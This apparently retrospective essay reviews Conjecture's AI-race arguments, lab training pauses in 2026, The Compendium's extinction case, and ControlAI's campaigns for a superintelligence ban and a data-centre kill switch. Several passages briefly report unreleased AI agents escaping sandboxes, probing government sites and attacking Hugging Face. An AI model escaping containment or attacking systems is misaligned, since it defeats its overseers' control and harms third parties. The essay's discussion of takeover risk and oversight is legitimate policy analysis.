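Omega's most relevant point was that Conjecture was under commercial pressure. Venture capitalists owned around a third of the company. If Conjecture found a successful product, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model, and Conjecture would then have to train leading models itself or pay its rivals for theirs. Miotti and Alfour had described the same pressure at other companies. Omega considered Conjecture's contribution to the race far smaller than that of OpenAI or Anthropic. A commenter asked how Omega could know that the investors didn't care about safety.

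Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, though they agreed their research output had been weak. They thought anyone worried about the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence, an idea ControlAI later took up. Omega replied that concerns about other companies didn't erase those about Conjecture. That is fair, but the critique is about whether to trust Conjecture with money or influence, and it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

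### How far the companies slowed down

In February 2023, Miotti and Alfour knew of no major AI lab that had slowed down or publicly expressed interest in doing so. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had done both.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes a second pause in September, which lasted until 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont.

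Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

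On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

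In their 2022 conversation, Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. Amodei says that Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague to show whose forecast was closer. Even a precise figure might not settle this, because Alfour thought it hard to tell alignment spending from public relations, and Christiano predicted that Alfour would decide the investments weren't real alignment.

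Christiano expected concern about AI to delay it by 3 to 6 months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by 1 to 2 years in his median bad case. Alfour agreed with those figures. Both companies stopped training for less than three months, and the effect on progress was smaller still. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

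The 14-day wait matters more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would bring the delay to about four months, within Christiano's lower range. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate does not independently support Lifland's.

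Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are so close together. Such a delay may well be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85. Anthropic's measures also look small by Amodei's own standard, since they would gain little more than a month and he had written in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

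## From the post to The Compendium and ControlAI's campaigns

Miotti and Alfour had admitted that their essay left out most of the reasoning behind it. They supplied much of that reasoning in *The Compendium* (2024), a far longer online text that they wrote with Connor Leahy, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. (It is unrelated to the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*.) Soon afterwards ControlAI, the group Miotti runs, began taking a much shorter version of the case to legislators. Shared authors and ideas connect the essay to these later efforts, but ControlAI's review of its first year of briefings doesn't mention the essay.

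### What The Compendium kept, added and dropped

The Compendium makes the same central claims about AGI, safety and the race as the 2023 post. It is still critical of RLHF, which it classes among "Whack-A-Mole fixes" that teach a model to stop showing a bad behaviour without removing its cause. On LessWrong, one reader asked what this was based on, since models do seem to carry good behaviour over to new situations. Another cited three recent papers, including one of their own, which found that chat models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it themselves when they have tools and work as agents. This evidence only partly supports The Compendium's view, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85 per cent of cases.

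The explanation of the race changed more. "AGI in sight" described it as a game of chicken, while *The Compendium* attributes it mainly to ideology, above all the belief of some company founders that AGI will create a utopia and that they are the right people to build it. Conjecture's leaders had said something similar in June 2023.

*The Compendium* also names electricity as the most likely obstacle, although Miotti and Alfour had asked readers not to name any. Readers could therefore check the claim, and one quickly found a mistake. *The Compendium* had compared the electricity use of data centres that train AI to that of up to 1,000 American households, but a cluster of 100,000 leading chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households. Its authors promised to check the calculation.

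The largest addition is an argument that AGI would lead to human extinction, a subject the essay had hardly touched. It starts by observing that powerful entities control weaker ones, as humans control other animals, many of which they have wiped out. It predicts that AI systems will become much more capable than people and act more and more independently, and that their goals will diverge from ours, so they could destroy us without any hostile intent. To show how hopeless a contest would be, The Compendium puts the odds of a chess player rated 1200 against a grandmaster rated 2500 at one in a million. The standard rating formula gives about 1 in 1,800. The same player's odds against the best chess program are roughly one in a million, so the error doesn't weaken the argument.

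Readers mostly disputed the step from power to extinction. One pointed out that generals command forces no civilian could resist, yet in most countries they don't seize power. Someone replied that a coup is hard because it needs many people to cooperate, and another reader thought that copies of a single AI might cooperate far more easily. Another commenter expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power lawfully, without a coup. One critic argued that the comparison with animals also supports the opposite conclusion, because people have set up nature reserves as they have grown more capable. These objections don't show that AGI would be safe, but they do show that superior power isn't enough for the conclusion. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the goals of AI systems will diverge from ours, which one reader found vague.

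The tone and practical advice also drew complaints. *The Compendium* recommends civic action, public communication and coordination. One reader thought it awkward to suggest that almost everyone is tackling the world's most important problem wrongly, and then to advise people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. The reader wanted more ambitious projects for people ready to change careers, and asked what the authors thought of government jobs, such as those at the British and American AI safety institutes.

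One of the authors replied that they had cut a section on how all this would combine to prevent extinction, because they couldn't explain it well enough in time. The author called government work good and necessary and said the next version should include bigger projects. An author was less receptive to the suggestion that they admit early on how crazy the claim sounds to most people, because the author thought such hedging makes writers sound far less certain than they are.

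### From deepfakes to superintelligence

Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023. An early campaign called for a ban on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people. In 2024 the group turned to superintelligence with *A Narrow Path*, a set of policies meant to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. One policy would forbid "unbounded" AI and so would make Conjecture's engineering idea a rule for governments to enforce.

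ControlAI has concentrated on briefing British legislators since November 2024. Its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to draft policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone with a part in the democratic process, and ask each of them to take a public position. In a review of the first year on LessWrong, Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), argued that preventing superintelligence will require money, political effort and diplomatic influence, which countries won't commit unless their leaders really understand the risk. Miotti also wrote that most legislators had never heard of the risk.

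In 2023 Miotti was writing for people who already worried about AI, and told them to question colleagues at AI companies, whereas ControlAI sends cold emails to members of parliament. The demand also changed, from a general wish that companies would slow down to a legal ban on superintelligence.

### What British legislators signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which it asks British legislators to sign, is milder than that. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services, warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't ask for a ban. On extinction, signatories agree only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. The statement replaces the long argument of *The Compendium*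 with an appeal to experts, which is probably wise in a half-hour meeting but leaves open how much of the argument a signatory accepts.

This matters because the number of signatures is ControlAI's main evidence of success. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, reports the support of over 125 British lawmakers below a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a visitor could easily think they all want a ban. Some of them have other priorities too. Luciana Berger, a peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

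The most detailed assessment of the British campaign is an EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft and supplied much of their data. The two writers acknowledged the conflict of interest and published their work so that others could criticise it.

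The campaign counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff did the parliamentary work, starting with no contacts and holding more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That is a high rate, although politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Over about 160 meetings, that rate would account for only about 80 of the signatures, so many legislators must have signed by email or before their meeting began.

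lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and found it at or near the top for speed. Their closest match was Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature. It gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, against 94 for ControlAI. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and only about half of its Westminster supporters are MPs. Both campaigns gained about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in one year.

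ControlAI had a harder task than either, because many MPs already cared about climate change and Europe, while hardly any had thought about superintelligence. Keeping pace with Zero Hour under those conditions is impressive, but ControlAI is still some way from changing the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign collected 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion, and though signing one commits an MP to very little, the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

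Most of ControlAI's supporters are also outside the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others in favour of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. The group has mostly not tried to meet ministers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

### Debates and a "kill switch"

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax, who has signed the statement, asked the question for a debate on 8 January 2026, and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for it. Fairfax cited a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, so ControlAI was not the only influence on him.

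Parallel Parliament (2026) records a debate on 29 January in which a speaker named ControlAI as part of a growing international coalition. The speaker compared AI with embryo research. Mary Warnock had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and the early rule later gave British researchers an advantage. The rule is a good precedent for setting a limit before a technology exists, but a weaker one for a global ban, since Britain could set it without other countries' agreement.

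In March 2026 the campaign produced its first proposed change to the law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on NC12, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The amendment would have given the government "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a failure or breach of important networks, and that this posed a threat such as a large-scale loss of essential services or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for a shutdown. Ministers would have had to explain any order to Parliament within seven days.

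ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that NC12 might have been the first law to define superintelligence. That is generous, because the definition appears only in a list of dangers that the government would have had to report on every six months, and the shutdown power didn't depend on it.

The power also applied only to AI available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An agent still in testing, like the one that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, would apparently not have been covered even if it had been running in a British data centre.

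MPs never voted on NC12. When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, they voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment that the government proposed in October, to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. This amendment is closer to another of June's amendments, on sharing data about such incidents, than to NC12.

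### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which does propose a ban. ControlAI wrote it with help from parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that anyone who developed superintelligence in Britain could face a large fine or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

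The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can override or get round human authorities. That is more precise than anything in *AGI in sight*, but it describes what a finished system could do. To prevent one, officials would have to act against systems that aren't yet superintelligent. The bill would let them monitor and restrict such "precursors", and its practical effect would depend mostly on how capable they decided a system had to be to count as one. They would stop a lot of useful AI if they set the threshold low, but might act too late if they set it high.

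ControlAI has been repeating its approach abroad. By May 2026 its one staff member in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Miotti and Leahy both testified at the Canadian parliament's hearings on superintelligence, which ControlAI credits to its work. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. The German effort is at an earlier stage. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international prohibition with verification, so signatories there commit to more than those in Britain. One line says that Canada should negotiate the deal, and was presumably copied from the Canadian version.

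On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but there is no public evidence that it was involved in Sanders's bill. The day the bill was unveiled, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

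### Could a ban work?

One LessWrong reader of *The Compendium* doubted that a ban was needed, thinking that close oversight and careful scaling had a decent chance of keeping AI systems reasonably aligned. Another reader thought that an uncharitable person could take its chapter on governance for "a manifesto for world domination", and that people with so little political support could never carry it out. The complaint about political support was reasonable in 2024, when hardly any legislator had taken a position. It is less convincing now that bills exist in two countries, although Out-Law expects little of the American one because it runs against the policy of President Trump and the Republican majority in Congress. The American bill's poor prospects are a serious weakness in the plan, since most of the leading companies are American.

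Amodei's objection to a pause, that an authoritarian country might build the technology instead, also applies to a ban. ControlAI answers that a national ban is only a first step. A coalition of countries would then enforce a worldwide ban through inspections and sanctions, much as governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who has signed ControlAI's statement, argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition.

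Browne's argument works for governments that share his view of the risk, but a government that believes it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to build it in secret while others held back. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep the weapons they already had, whereas this ban would require the leading AI powers to give up the thing they are competing for. So ControlAI is probably right that persuasion has to come first, but it is much less certain that a few hundred briefings can persuade the governments that matter most.

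The British government has moved only a little. The prime minister who took office in 2026 appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, and Berger told Ahmed this was significant. In July Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety should be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He warned that the danger of losing control of AI would grow the longer governments delayed international talks.

ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under the previous government, but no public evidence shows that the briefing led to the new minister's appointment. Having a minister in cabinet also falls short of the binding regulation that the legislators had signed in support of.
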